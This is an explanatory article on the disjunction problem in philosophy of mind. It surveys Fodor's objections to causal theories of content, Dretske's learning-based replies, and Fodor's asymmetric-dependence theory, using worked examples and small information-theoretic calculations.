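# The Disjunction Problem: Telling Misrepresentation from Broad, Vague or Indeterminate Content

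## What is the disjunction problem?

The disjunction problem is a problem in the philosophy of mind about how a mental state can be wrong. It arises for theories on which a state gets its meaning from its causes, so that a thought is about horses because horses cause it. A cow seen at dusk will sometimes cause the same thought, and most people would call that mistaking a cow for a horse. But if causes fix meaning, it seems that the thought should be about such cows as well as horses. It would then mean "horse or cow at dusk", and the response to the cow would be correct. The name comes from that "or", since logicians call a statement of the form "A or B" a disjunction.

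The best-known statement of the disjunction problem comes from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) examined a family of causal theories developed largely at the University of Wisconsin. Dennis Stampe had proposed one in 1977 and Fred Dretske a much fuller one in 1981. Fodor thought that some kind of causal theory was the best hope of explaining how thoughts can be about things at all, but he objected that these theories left no room for error. They therefore faced what he called Plato's problem, which is to explain how false belief is possible. Philosophers have since proposed many answers, but none is generally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*.

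### Vehicle, content and tokening

The position of the needle on a car's fuel gauge is a *vehicle*, a physical state that represents something. What it represents, for instance that the tank is empty, is its *content*. Each occasion on which the needle drops to E is a *tokening* of the vehicle. The content sets a correctness condition, which in this case is that the tank is empty at that moment. A tokening that doesn't meet its correctness condition is a *misrepresentation*, as when a float sticks and the needle drops to E with forty litres in the tank.

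Content belongs to the kind of state (needle at E) and stays the same across occasions, while correctness belongs to the single tokening. When the float sticks, the needle at E must therefore still mean "empty", or the reading could not be wrong. If the needle at E had meant "tank empty or float stuck" all along, that reading would have been right, and so would every later reading that a stuck float produced. No one reads a fuel gauge this way, because the manufacturer built it to show fuel. Fodor makes the same observation about a voltmeter with corroded terminals. A reading of zero means that there is no voltage, not that there is either no voltage or corrosion, and people know this because they know what a voltmeter is for.

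Causal theorists generally assume that thoughts have content that nobody had to assign, unlike a red octagon at a road junction, which means "stop" only because people have arranged that it should. The vehicle of a thought about horses is presumably something like the firing of a group of neurons, and in an artificial neural network it would be a pattern of activation. A scientist who finds cells that fire at horses may call them horse cells. That name is an *intended label*, meaning one that an observer attaches to the state, and it may or may not match what the firing represents. The question is where the unassigned content comes from, and what makes it "horse" rather than something wider.

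The natural starting point for a theory of content is the way events carry information about one another. Smoke in a forest means fire, and a certain kind of spot means measles. But this kind of meaning cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" can be meaningful and false, whereas if her spots mean measles, then she has measles. The same goes for *correlational information*, which a vehicle carries about a condition whenever the vehicle's presence changes that condition's probability (Dretske's own definition is stricter). Correlations can be stronger or weaker, but, as Fodor remarks, there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. A causal theorist therefore has to explain misrepresentation in terms of relations that cannot themselves be false.

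### The crude causal theory

Fodor gives two reasons for rejecting the older idea that a thought represents whatever it resembles, as a portrait resembles its sitter. First, if a picture resembles a horse, the horse also resembles the picture, but it doesn't represent the picture. Second, a thought about a particular tiger would resemble any other tiger that looked the same, though it isn't about that other tiger. Causation is a better starting point because it runs in one direction and distinguishes between individuals that look alike. A photograph shows Judy and not her identical twin Trudy because Judy played a part in producing it.

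Causation also appeals to philosophers in this tradition because it can be described without words such as "means", "refers", "believes" or "true". They want a *naturalistic* account, one that states what it takes for a vehicle to represent something without using such words.

The simplest theory of this kind, which Fodor later named the *crude causal theory*, is that a vehicle means whatever reliably causes it. Fodor's wording in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* is stronger. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) report in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a critical review of the book, that he takes a symbol to express a property when it is a natural law that all instances of the property, and only those, cause tokenings of the symbol.

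Both "all" and "only" cause problems. "All" is too strong, because many horses, including those of ancient Athens, never cause a thought in anyone now living. But a causal theorist can't simply delete the word, as Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory. If some cats never cause the cat symbol, he argues, then the symbol might mean only the cats that do cause it, or only the black-and-white ones. "All" keeps the content from becoming too narrow, while "only" keeps it from becoming too broad, and the cow is a problem for "only".

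In the derivation below, R is the vehicle, and the animals Fodor used in 1987 replace the letters S and T he used in 1984.

1. Horses reliably cause tokenings of R, so by the crude causal theory R means "horse".
2. Now and then a cow at dusk causes a tokening of R.
3. If R means "horse", that tokening is false. Fodor calls such tokenings "wild".
4. But the cow at dusk was enough to bring R about, just as a horse is. Whatever gave horses their place in the content of R gives cows at dusk a place too.
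5. So R means "horse or cow at dusk".
6. A cow at dusk satisfies that content. The tokening is true, and it was never wild.

The argument depends on the fourth step, which applies to more than cows. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian generalizes it. A symbol is applied falsely when it is applied to something outside its extension (the set of things it is true of), but on the crude theory any property that can cause the symbol is automatically in the extension. Cummins makes the point in terms of evidence, arguing that any reason the causal theorist has for thinking that R misrepresents the cow is, for that theorist, a better reason to think that somebody has misdescribed R's content.

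Fodor has an even shorter argument for this result. A picture can resemble a merely possible thing, such as a unicorn, but a merely possible thing can't cause anything. So any state of affairs that causes R must actually obtain. If what causes R is also what would make R true, then R is true every time it occurs.

A naturalistic theory can't exclude the tokenings caused by cows as mistakes, even though they are mistakes on the ordinary view, because it would first have to explain in naturalistic terms what makes a tokening a mistake.

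Another reply is that the theory requires reliable causes, and cows cause R only occasionally. Cummins answers, first, that a cause becomes reliable under a sufficiently detailed description. This cow produced R in some exact combination of light, distance and angle, and it would do so again in that combination. Second, some errors are perfectly regular. A person who has never learned to tell shrews from mice will take every shrew for a mouse, so unreliability can't be what makes these cases errors.

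It is clearer what would count as a solution than how to find one. According to Boghossian, a solution must identify a property that one can specify without semantic terms, and that a cause of a symbol has if and only if it belongs in the symbol's extension. If the symbol R means "horse", horses must have this property and cows at dusk must lack it. Causing R can't be the property, because both cause R.

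### The horse and the cow in numbers

Fodor's 1984 argument relies on the premise that causal theories contain a kind of principle of charity, under which a symbol is taken to represent whatever it correlates with best. A small calculation shows how the premise works. Suppose that, in 1,000 encounters, R occurs at every horse, at every cow seen at dusk, and at nothing else.

| Encounter | R occurs | R does not occur |
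|---|---|---|
| Horse | 500 | 0 |
| Cow at dusk | 20 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 480 |

A standard measure of correlation is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For something that happens with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

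R occurs in 520 of the 1,000 encounters, so the uncertainty about whether R will occur in a given encounter is H(0.52) = 0.9988 bits. The information that R carries about a condition is this figure minus whatever uncertainty about R remains once it is known whether the condition holds. (Mutual information is symmetrical, so it makes no difference from which side one works it out.)

Start with the condition "horse". In the 500 encounters with a horse, R always occurs and no uncertainty remains. In the 500 encounters without one, R occurs 20 times, a rate of 0.04, and H(0.04) = 0.2423. The average uncertainty that remains is therefore

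0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2423 = 0.1211 bits,

and the information R carries about "horse" is 0.9988 − 0.1211 = 0.8777, or about 0.88 bits.

R occurs in all 520 encounters that meet the condition "horse or cow at dusk" and in none of the other 480. It leaves no uncertainty about whether the condition is met, so it carries the full 0.9988 bits.

So the disjunction comes out as R's content, which eliminates the errors. Of R's 520 tokenings, 20 are false if R means "horse", but none are if it means "horse or cow at dusk". No rival could beat the disjunction, because R cannot carry more information about anything than the initial uncertainty about R, and the disjunction already reaches that limit.

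A second comparison suggests that the result correlation gives here is not an error that a more careful statistic would avoid. Suppose that 20 of the 500 horses were Shetland ponies, and that someone proposes "horse other than a Shetland pony" as the content of R.

| Candidate content | Encounters that fit it | Information carried by R | False tokenings of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow at dusk | 20 | 0.02 bits | 500 |
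| Horse other than a Shetland pony | 480 | 0.80 bits | 40 |
| Horse | 500 | 0.88 bits | 20 |
| Horse or cow at dusk | 520 | 1.00 bits | 0 |

Including ponies in the content of R raises the figure from 0.80 to 0.88, and including cows as well raises it to 1.00. Each change moves 20 animals that trigger R from outside the content to inside it, although the first seems to get the content right and the second seems to explain away an error. A rule that excluded the cows because they are rare would also exclude the ponies.

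The example favors the disjunction by having every cow at dusk trigger R. Suppose instead that only 20 of 100 cows at dusk triggered R, and that there were also 500 horses and 400 other things. The figure for "horse" is still 0.88 bits, but the figure for "horse or cow at dusk" falls to 0.66 because the condition now includes 80 encounters that did not trigger R. "Horse" is then the better correlated of the two contents, so the 20 cow tokenings count as errors.

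That is a gain for the causal theorist, but Cummins's point about description removes most of it. The 20 cows that triggered R presumably differed from the 80 that didn't. Perhaps they stood side-on, with their heads up and the light behind them. Then the content "horse, or cow side-on against the light at dusk" again scores 1.00 bits, with no false tokenings. As long as some description separates the encounters in which R occurred from those in which it didn't, there is a content on which R has never been wrong.

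A theorist can rule out descriptions like "horse or cow at dusk". Robert Rupert did something similar in 1999, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He restricted his causal theory to natural kinds, which are groupings, such as species, that exist in nature whether or not anyone has a use for them. The restriction gives the right answer about horses because "horse" is a natural kind and "horse or cow at dusk" isn't. But it leaves the theory with no account of thoughts about chairs or Tuesdays, even though a person can also be wrong about what day it is.

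The problem remains even if a person never meets a misleading cow. If someone lived where no cow was ever out at dusk, R would correlate perfectly with horses over that person's life. But a cow at dusk would still trigger R if one appeared, and the theories Fodor discusses rely on laws, which cover what would happen as well as what did. Fodor cites Dretske's own view of a similar case, in which a person lives on a planet with two liquids, H₂O and a different compound called XYZ, and learns the concept of water from samples of only one. Dretske holds that when this person believes something is water, they believe it is H₂O or XYZ. The content includes the liquid the person never sampled because it would have produced the same response.

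A causal theorist who wants to count the tokening caused by a cow as an error must therefore give up the principle that a vehicle means what it correlates with best. Some other natural fact has to make "horse" the content, even though "horse or cow at dusk" better matches what has caused the vehicle's tokenings.

### Horse, light or retina?

The question about cows is easily confused with another, which philosophers call the *distance problem*. When a horse causes R, light reflects from the horse and forms a pattern on the retina, and signals then travel up the optic nerve until R occurs. Each of these events is a cause of R, so why does R represent the horse and not the light or the pattern on the retina?

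The two problems are closely related in this example. A cow at dusk triggers R because it produces much the same pattern on the retina as a horse does. If that pattern was present in all 520 encounters in which R occurred, and in no others, then R also carries 1.00 bits of information about the pattern. Choosing "horse-like pattern on the retina" as R's content would then remove every error, just as choosing the disjunction does.

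But the candidates are related in different ways. A horse and a cow at dusk are alternative causes at the same distance from the animal's brain, and only one of them is present on a given evening. A horse and its retinal pattern are present together, with the horse acting on the brain through the pattern. A theory can rule out one kind of alternative without ruling out the other. Suppose that only causes operating in good light, at close range and with a clear view help to fix content. This would exclude the cow at dusk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it would not exclude the retinal pattern, because a horse acts on the brain through such a pattern even in the best possible light. Conversely, a theory might establish that R represents animals and not patterns of light, without determining whether R means "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk".

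Boghossian quotes Fodor's reply to the distance problem. Fodor argues that there is no fixed list of patterns by which cows make people think of cows. A glimpse or a whiff will do, and for an observer with the right background knowledge nearly anything might. Any list would be open-ended, and Fodor holds that an open-ended list can't be the meaning of a simple mental symbol. Boghossian sees room to doubt this and accepts it only for the sake of argument. The reply is surely strongest for human beings, who know a great deal about cows. For a simple animal or device with a handful of routes from sensor to vehicle, somebody could write out the full list.

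### Thoughts of horses that are not about anything in view

So far, every unwanted cause of R has been something that a person mistook for a horse, but many unwanted causes involve no such mistake. For example, someone who is asked which animal used to pull the milk cart will think of a horse, so the question causes a tokening of R. The person has made no error, and nobody supposes that R means "horse or question about milk carts".

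Boghossian gives a case in which the thought that platypuses are not mammals (itself false) leads someone to think that cows are. The second thought is true, but no cow caused it. The crude causal theory handles this as badly as it handles error, because it makes the symbol mean "cow or platypus-thought". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the question is what kind of animal is named "Fido", and the moral is that philosophers have been too quick to treat the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as two aspects of the same issue, since the disjunction problem can arise where there is no false belief.

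The reason lies in what a tokening is used for. When someone sees a shape in a field and thinks "horse", the thought applies to the thing in the field and is false if that thing isn't a horse. When someone thinks of a horse in answer to a question about milk carts, the question causes the thought, but the thought isn't about the question. The thought may still be false, for example if the local dairy used donkeys, but not because the question isn't a horse.

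This makes a solution harder to find, because it would not be enough to identify circumstances in which people make no errors and then infer the meaning of R from its causes there. Saddles, racing results and other people's remarks remind people of horses even when they are making no error. Fodor came to regard this as the deeper difficulty. In a passage that Boghossian quotes, he writes of the "robustness" of meaning: all sorts of things cause tokenings of "cow", and the tokenings all still mean *cow*. A situation in which only the right things caused the symbol would have to be free of thinking as well as error. Boghossian counts robustness as a serious objection to any theory that bases meaning on such a situation.

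Some causes are hard to classify as either part of a representation's content or sources of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a dose of LSD, a brain tumour and a well-placed microelectrode among the things that might set off a mental representation of a dog. The result is an error if the person becomes convinced that there is a dog in the room, but not if a dog merely comes to mind. In both cases, the crude causal theory wrongly includes the drug in the representation's content.

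### Four verdicts on one cow

In the case of the cow at dusk, unlike the question about milk carts, someone looked at an animal and R occurred in response, so it makes sense to ask whether the response was correct. The ordinary answer is no, but the crude causal theory implies that it was. Two other answers are possible, because R's content may have no sharp boundary, or the facts may not settle what its content is. Fodor set the last possibility aside in 1984, remarking that even a good naturalistic condition for representing something might allow more than one answer to what a symbol represents.

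A broad content such as "large grazing animal" leads to the same verdict as the disjunction, since a cow satisfies it. Unlike the disjunction, it also covers cows in full daylight, so if R means "large grazing animal", any such cow among the 480 other things was a miss.

The record of 1,000 encounters is the same under all four verdicts. R occurred 520 times, and 20 of those times the animal was a cow.

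| Verdict | The cow tokening |
|---|---|
| Error | R means "horse", the animal is a cow, and the tokening is false. |
| Disjunctive content | R means "horse or cow at dusk", and the cow makes the tokening true. |
| Vague content | R means something like "horse-like animal", a cow at dusk is a borderline case, and the tokening is neither clearly true nor clearly false. |
| Indeterminate content | The facts that fix content leave both "horse" and "horse or cow at dusk" in place, so the tokening is false on one reading and true on the other, and nothing decides between them. |

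## Can the conditions of learning fix what a state means?

When Fodor named the disjunction problem in 1984, one of the theories he was attacking already included an answer to it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske had proposed that a state acquires its content while a person or animal is learning, and that only its causes during that period determine what it means. If R came to mean "horse" during a childhood spent looking at horses, a cow that triggers R years later can't change its meaning, so that tokening is false. Dretske revised the theory in "Misrepresentation" (1986) and again in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), but he continued to rely on learning.

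### Why information cannot be false

Dretske starts from a notion of information that is much stricter than correlation. As Dretske (1983) explains in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. The second condition ensures that the signal adds something. The probabilities must also reflect a lawful connection. If two telephones happen always to ring together, neither ring carries information about the other.

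Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough for a signal to carry information. A signal might then make it 0.91 probable that an animal is brown and 0.91 probable that it is a horse, and still not carry the information that it is a brown horse, because the probability of both could be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, and so not carry the information that A, even though each link meets the threshold. Finally, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know, before looking, that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

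Hardly anything is certain; the spring in a meter, for example, could snap. Dretske replies that we assume a stable background when we talk about information. He calls this background the *channel conditions* and assigns departures from it a probability of zero.

Under this definition, information can't be false. If R carries the information that a horse is present, the probability of a horse given R is 1, so R never occurs without one. If a cow triggers R even once under the same channel conditions, the probability was below 1 and R never carried that information. In the earlier record of 1,000 encounters, horses caused 500 of R's 520 tokenings, which gives a probability of about 0.96 if frequencies are a fair guide. So R doesn't carry the information "horse", though it does carry "horse or cow at dusk". Dretske accepts that information can't be false, remarking that false information is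 no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so he needs something else to account for them.

### Lessons with birds and horses

Dretske explains misrepresentation by distinguishing a type of state from its individual tokenings. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at that place, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. It still means this when a careless mapmaker has coloured a dry field blue. Dretske thinks that learning gives neural structures a similar job, although nobody assigns it to them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information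 about birds, so the child has a false belief.

Nothing yet excludes broader contents, because anything that carries the information that an animal is a horse also carries the information that it is a horse or a cow. In 1981, Dretske proposed that a state's content is the most specific information it carries, from which all the rest follows. By this rule, if R carried the information "horse" throughout the learning period, its content is "horse", and "horse or cow" is only a consequence of that content.

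Fodor objects that R did not carry this information even then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with a pupil who is learning about dogs and might have seen a fox just before the lessons ended. Similarly, a cow at dusk would have triggered R during the learning period, and it was luck that none walked by. Since information depends on laws, the probability of a horse given R was already below 1, and the child learned to detect "horse or cow at dusk".

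Dretske's own treatment of another case makes this hard to dismiss. All water contains oxygen atoms, yet a child learning about water does not acquire the concept of something containing oxygen. Dretske's reason is that the child would not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen but may never have come up in the lessons. If responses to such samples can show that this child's concept is narrower than "contains oxygen", the other child's response to the aeroplane should show that the concept that child learned is wider than "bird".

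The teacher would have corrected a child who called the cow a horse, because the teacher meant to teach "horse". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, appealing to this correction would explain the content of the child's state by the content of the teacher's, which a naturalistic theory can't do.

Fodor also objected that no principled line marks the end of learning. Children use words correctly and incorrectly for years before they settle on a usage, and adults go on correcting themselves. If the child sees the cow at dusk while still learning to tell large animals apart, a defender of the theory needs to say whether R has its content yet. Cummins considers stipulating that a period counts as learning only if the state becomes a perfect indicator by the end of it. He warns that there may be no such periods, since animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming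 perfect at it. The theory also doesn't cover representations that a creature is born with. Dretske explained their content by natural selection, but that is a different theory.

Dretske might say instead that dusk breaches the channel conditions, as a snapped spring does, so the cow never lowered the probability. But then the choice of channel conditions, rather than learning, excludes the cow.

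### Normal and ideal conditions

Some philosophers have relied on the conditions directly, as Dennis Stampe did in 1977 with what he called *fidelity conditions*. A tree usually adds one ring a year, but in a year of terrible weather it may add none. So twelve rings mean twelve years, provided that the weather has been normal. Applied to R, the idea gives the restriction to good light and a clear view mentioned earlier. That restriction excludes the cow whether or not one appeared during anyone's lessons.

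The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Fodor made to this. First, if R occurs under good conditions only when a horse is present, it also occurs under those conditions only when a horse in good light is present. Why should the content include the horse but not the light? Second, even if R means "horse" in good light, it doesn't follow that it means "horse" at dusk. R could mean "horse" by day and "horse or cow" at dusk, in which case the cow tokening would be correct. To count it as an error, the theorist has to show that the daytime content still applies at dusk, and listing the daytime conditions doesn't show that.

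It is also unclear which conditions are the good ones. Daylight helps people recognise horses but not stars, so we seem to need to know what a state is about before we can say which conditions suit it. Cummins raises a version of this objection to theories that treat the mind as a kind of computer. On these theories, people recognise a cat by attending to it and drawing inferences from what they already know about cats. Any conditions that guaranteed recognition would therefore include the right background knowledge, which consists of representations.

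Fodor replied that a theory needn't describe the mechanism. It need only say that some mechanism reliably connects cats with the "cat" state, which it can do without semantic words. In *Covariance II*, Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid that people once believed heat to be, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That definition picks something out without explaining it. Fodor's reply therefore technically satisfies naturalism, but it doesn't help much with the cow. One can point to an occasion when a horse caused R and say "conditions like those", but whether dusk is sufficiently like them was the point in dispute.

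### A compass in a bacterium

In 1986 Dretske turned to functions, holding that a state means that something is so if its function is to indicate that it is so. He no longer required a strict law for indication, only a local regularity. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as squirrels don't press the button. What a state has the function of indicating can then differ from what it indicates on a particular occasion. For example, a fuel gauge whose float sticks still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, even though it no longer does so.

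People give gauges their functions, so Dretske looked for a case in nature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called *magnetosomes*, which line up with the earth's magnetic field like compass needles and turn the bacterium with them. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that swims in that direction reaches the sediment, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed, so one moved to the North Atlantic swims up into the surface water and dies. A bar magnet held near a northern bacterium can also steer it to the surface.

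Whether the bacterium then misrepresents its surroundings depends on what the state of its magnets means. *Naturalizing Semantics* (Slater 1990), a doctoral dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, sets out the candidates, three of which are enough to show the difficulty.

| Candidate content | With the bar magnet nearby |
|---|---|
| The magnetic field here runs this way | True |
| The earth's magnetic north is this way | False |
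| Oxygen-free water is this way | False |

In the bacterium's normal habitat the three conditions occur together, so its history fits all of them. The bar magnet separates them, but the bacterium turns, swims and dies in the same way whichever one its magnets represent. Its death doesn't show that the magnets were wrong, because they may have indicated the local field accurately in a place where following the field is fatal.

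Dretske leaned towards this modest reading. He compared the bacterium with a fruit fly whose light sensor helps it reach humid places, because dark places tend to be humid. The sensor indicates light, and nothing in the fly needs to indicate humidity. He concluded that organisms this simple have no clear capacity for misrepresentation. Slater replies that the magnets would probably not have evolved if the field had not led the bacteria to oxygen-free water, but this explains content by selection rather than learning.

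### What flexible learning adds

The bacterium has only one route from the world to its steering, and Dretske thought that additional routes would make the difference. Cummins illustrates the idea with a bacterium that also has a temperature sensor, which is useful because surface water is usually warmer than deep water. Either sensor can trigger an internal state, R, which changes the bacterium's course. R indicates the direction of oxygen-free water, whichever sensor triggers it. It doesn't indicate the direction of the field or the temperature, because either one could have triggered it without the other.

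One could still say that R means "the field has shifted or the temperature has changed". To answer this, Dretske added conditioning, the kind of learning in which a new stimulus comes to trigger an old response after the two have occurred together. A creature that can learn this way has no fixed list of stimuli that trigger R. The triggers change over its life, but they are all signs of the same distant condition. Dretske concluded that this condition is the only thing R could have the function of indicating throughout, so R is false when a trigger occurs without it.

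This reply addresses the distance problem, but it doesn't show that a state caused by horses, and by cows at dusk, means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at dusk". Cummins points out that if both mice and shrews cause a state, Dretske can exclude shrews only by asking whether they would cause it under ideal conditions. Learning new triggers doesn't help either. A child may learn that a whinny is a sign of a horse, but any sure sign of a horse is also a sure sign of "horse or cow at dusk", so the disjunction stays constant as the child learns, just as "horse" does.

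Slater doubts that the argument works even for distance, because Dretske needs "stays the same" to mean "could not change" at one step and "has not changed" at another. An animal might be able to learn new triggers for R but have lived such a sheltered life that a single nearby stimulus has always set it off. Because the animal can learn, it is false that R's trigger could not change, but it would be odd to deny R the function of indicating that stimulus merely because things might have gone differently. If the claim is only that the trigger has not changed, it is true, and the nearby stimulus is still a candidate for R's content.

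### Indicators that learning puts to work

Learning has a more definite role in the 1988 theory. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990), a commentary on the book, illustrates this with a rat in a Skinner box, where pressing a bar delivers food when a light is on. Some state of the rat, C, already indicates that the light is on, but at first C has no effect on bar-pressing. Through training, C comes to cause the rat to press the bar *because* C indicates the condition under which pressing delivers food. Indicating that condition then becomes C's function, and C represents it. If C later occurs when the light is off, it misrepresents.

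This account needs no teacher with intentions, since food connects C to the bar. It also lets a creature's surroundings limit what C indicates. A cow at dusk would count against "horse" only if such cows were actually part of the environment, which gives Dretske a partial reply to Fodor's point about the cow that might have walked by.

This protection has a drawback, which Stich illustrates with butterflies. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds that eat one learn to avoid them. Viceroys look almost the same but lack the monarch's foul-tasting substance. Where there are no viceroys, the state that makes a bird avoid butterflies indicates monarchs. Where viceroys are common, it indicates "monarch or viceroy", because the bird can't tell them apart. Stich imagines a region with many viceroys at one end, none at the other and a gradual decline in between. If a bird in the middle avoids a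 rare viceroy, he sees no principled way to decide whether it has mistaken the viceroy for a monarch or correctly identified a "monarch or viceroy", because there is no definite point at which the indicated condition changes.

Even at the ends of the range, the results are uncomfortable, because errors that were common during learning become part of the content. A bird that grew up among viceroys makes no mistake when it avoids one, though it misses an edible meal for the same reason as a bird that does make a mistake. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the more extreme possibility that nothing is really coloured and experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. She argues that theories such as Dretske's have difficulty allowing for this. There would have been no early period in which the experiences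 were right.

The rat's state is hard to interpret for another reason. In Stich's version of the box, the experimenter's switch turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed and that pressing the bar will bring food. Stich complains that Dretske offers no analysis of function that would decide which of these C has the function of indicating. If someone cut the wire to the food dispenser and left the light on, C would be true if it means that the light is on, but false if it means that pressing the bar will bring food. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, likewise concludes that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails.

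Slater's most serious objection is to the assumption that learning tracks the facts. She cites experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which two groups of rats heard a tone that was always accompanied by a shock. One group also received shocks without the tone, and those rats did not learn to fear the tone. The probability of a shock given the tone was 1 for both groups, so indication in Dretske's strict sense wasn't enough to produce learning.

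Animals also learn when there is nothing to indicate. They develop an aversion to harmless food that merely tastes unfamiliar, and they go on avoiding things long after the danger has passed. In his 1986 argument, by contrast, Dretske defines learning as a process in which every new trigger is a genuine sign of the distant condition. Slater calls a creature that learns only in this way a Perfect Learner and points out that no actual animal is one. Some of a real animal's new triggers are misleading, so R may not indicate any one distant condition throughout. If it doesn't, there is no such condition for R to misrepresent. Dretske could reply that animals learn accurately from the world as they experience it, but that experience already involves representation. Slater concludes that Dretske has shown that error is logically possible but has not explained how any actual creature makes errors.

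She was writing about the 1986 paper, but the 1988 theory seems open to the same objection. Suppose a rat eats a harmless new food, falls ill from something else and then avoids the food. The state that learning has recruited indicates a certain taste. It never indicated poison, so it can't have acquired the function of indicating poison. On Dretske's account, then, the rat is not mistaken about the food.

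## Can one cause's dependence on another fix what a state means?

Dretske looked to R's past to explain why it means "horse". In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor looked instead at how R's present causes depend on one another. He argued that cows at dusk trigger R only because horses do, but horses would still trigger R if cows didn't. Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*. On his view, R means "horse" because all its other causes depend on horses in this way.

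The idea began with Fodor's observation, quoted by Jones and colleagues, that nobody can say "that's a horse" falsely unless there is already a way of saying it truly, while the reverse doesn't hold. He then restated this as a claim about causes, to keep the words "truly" and "falsely" out of the theory.

### Which link survives?

We can apply the theory to the cow by breaking one causal link at a time. Suppose the person learns to recognise cows in poor light from the way they hold their heads. Cows at dusk no longer trigger R, but horses still do. Now suppose instead that the person forgets what horses look like. Horses no longer trigger R, and neither do cows at dusk, which only triggered it by looking like horses. The link from horses can survive without the link from cows, but not the other way round. So R means "horse", and the tokening caused by the cow is false.

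If R meant "horse or cow", neither animal's link to R would depend on the other's. As Cummins points out in *Covariance II*, the causes of a genuinely disjunctive state are on a par. For example, a farmhand might have a state that means "horse or cow" because those are the animals he has to feed. If he forgot what one of them looks like, the other would still trigger the state.

Fodor also has to deal with the disjunction as a single cause, since it seems to be a law that anything that is a horse or a cow at dusk causes R. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory handles this because the disjunctive law depends on the law about horses, and not the reverse. If cows at dusk stopped causing R, the disjunctive law would fail but the law about horses would remain. If the law about horses failed, the disjunctive law would fail too.

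How often each animal triggered R makes no difference to asymmetric dependence, so the disjunction's closer correlation with R is no reason to prefer it to "horse" as R's content.

### The conditions in 1987 and 1990

In 1987 Fodor presented asymmetric dependence as a necessary condition for error. Cow tokenings of R are wild only if horses would cause R even if cows didn't, and cows wouldn't cause R if horses didn't. In *A Theory of Content* (1990) he gave a fuller set of conditions, which together are supposed to be enough to give a state its content. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists four. Applied to the example, R means "horse" if:

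1. It is a law that horses cause R.
2. Horses have actually caused some tokenings of R.
3. If anything else actually causes R, its doing so depends asymmetrically on horses causing R.
4. Things other than horses have actually caused some tokenings of R.

The third condition is central to the theory. The fourth requires R to be robust. Without it, an effect that only one kind of thing ever produces would pass the test, because the third condition would have nothing to apply to. Many ordinary effects would then mean their causes, and Fodor wanted to avoid "pansemanticism", his name for the view that everything means something.

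The word "depends" needs a careful definition here. Mariano recounts an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who pointed out that the sound "cow" might have meant "tree". In a world where it did, trees would cause people to make the sound and cows wouldn't, so the sound can evidently have other causes without the link to cows. Fodor replied that Block's world contains two changes, since it removes the link with cows and also adds an independent link with trees. Dependence is a matter of which worlds are nearest to ours, meaning those that differ from it least. Boghossian quotes the resulting definition, which for R requires a possible world in which only horses trigger R. That world must be nearer to ours than any in which other things trigger R and horses don't.

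The dependence must also hold at a single time. Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell only because food had made them salivate first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Fodor answers that this dependence is historical. Once a dog has learned to respond to the bell, the bell could still make it salivate for a while even if food no longer did. In Fodor's theory, breaking the fundamental link must break all the others at the same moment.

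Cummins tests this with a story about a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that a girl, Broomhilda, has never seen one and learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Cummins argues that the state she acquires means "mouse", because only a mouse will do for the potion. But shrews trigger the state only because she is training to catch mice, and mice would trigger it only because she practised on shrews, so neither link seems more basic. Fodor would reply that the order of learning is irrelevant, and that her present dispositions make the link with mice primary. Cummins finds this ad hoc. It is also unclear which of her dispositions would make that link primary, since she couldn't recognise a mouse if she saw one.

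### What the theory gains

Because only present dependence counts, Fodor doesn't need Dretske's learning period. He doesn't need to specify good viewing conditions either, since the link between cows and R depends on the link between horses and R in any light.

The theory also covers tokenings that aren't errors. A question about milk carts can trigger R by making someone think of a horse, but it wouldn't if horses didn't trigger R. R's content therefore excludes the question for the same reason it excludes the cow. This is an advantage over theories that rely on circumstances in which only horses trigger R.

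Boghossian doubts that Fodor has escaped such circumstances. The definition of nearness refers to a world where only horses cause R, and Boghossian argues that it must, because otherwise nothing would show that the other links depend on the link with horses rather than on some combination of links. Fodor accepted that his theory refers to such worlds, but replied that they needn't be possible under the actual laws of psychology, because he only compares their distances from ours. Boghossian grants this difference but denies that it helps, because Fodor still has to say, in non-semantic terms, what such a world is like and why it is nearer.

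### Robust meaning without the asymmetry

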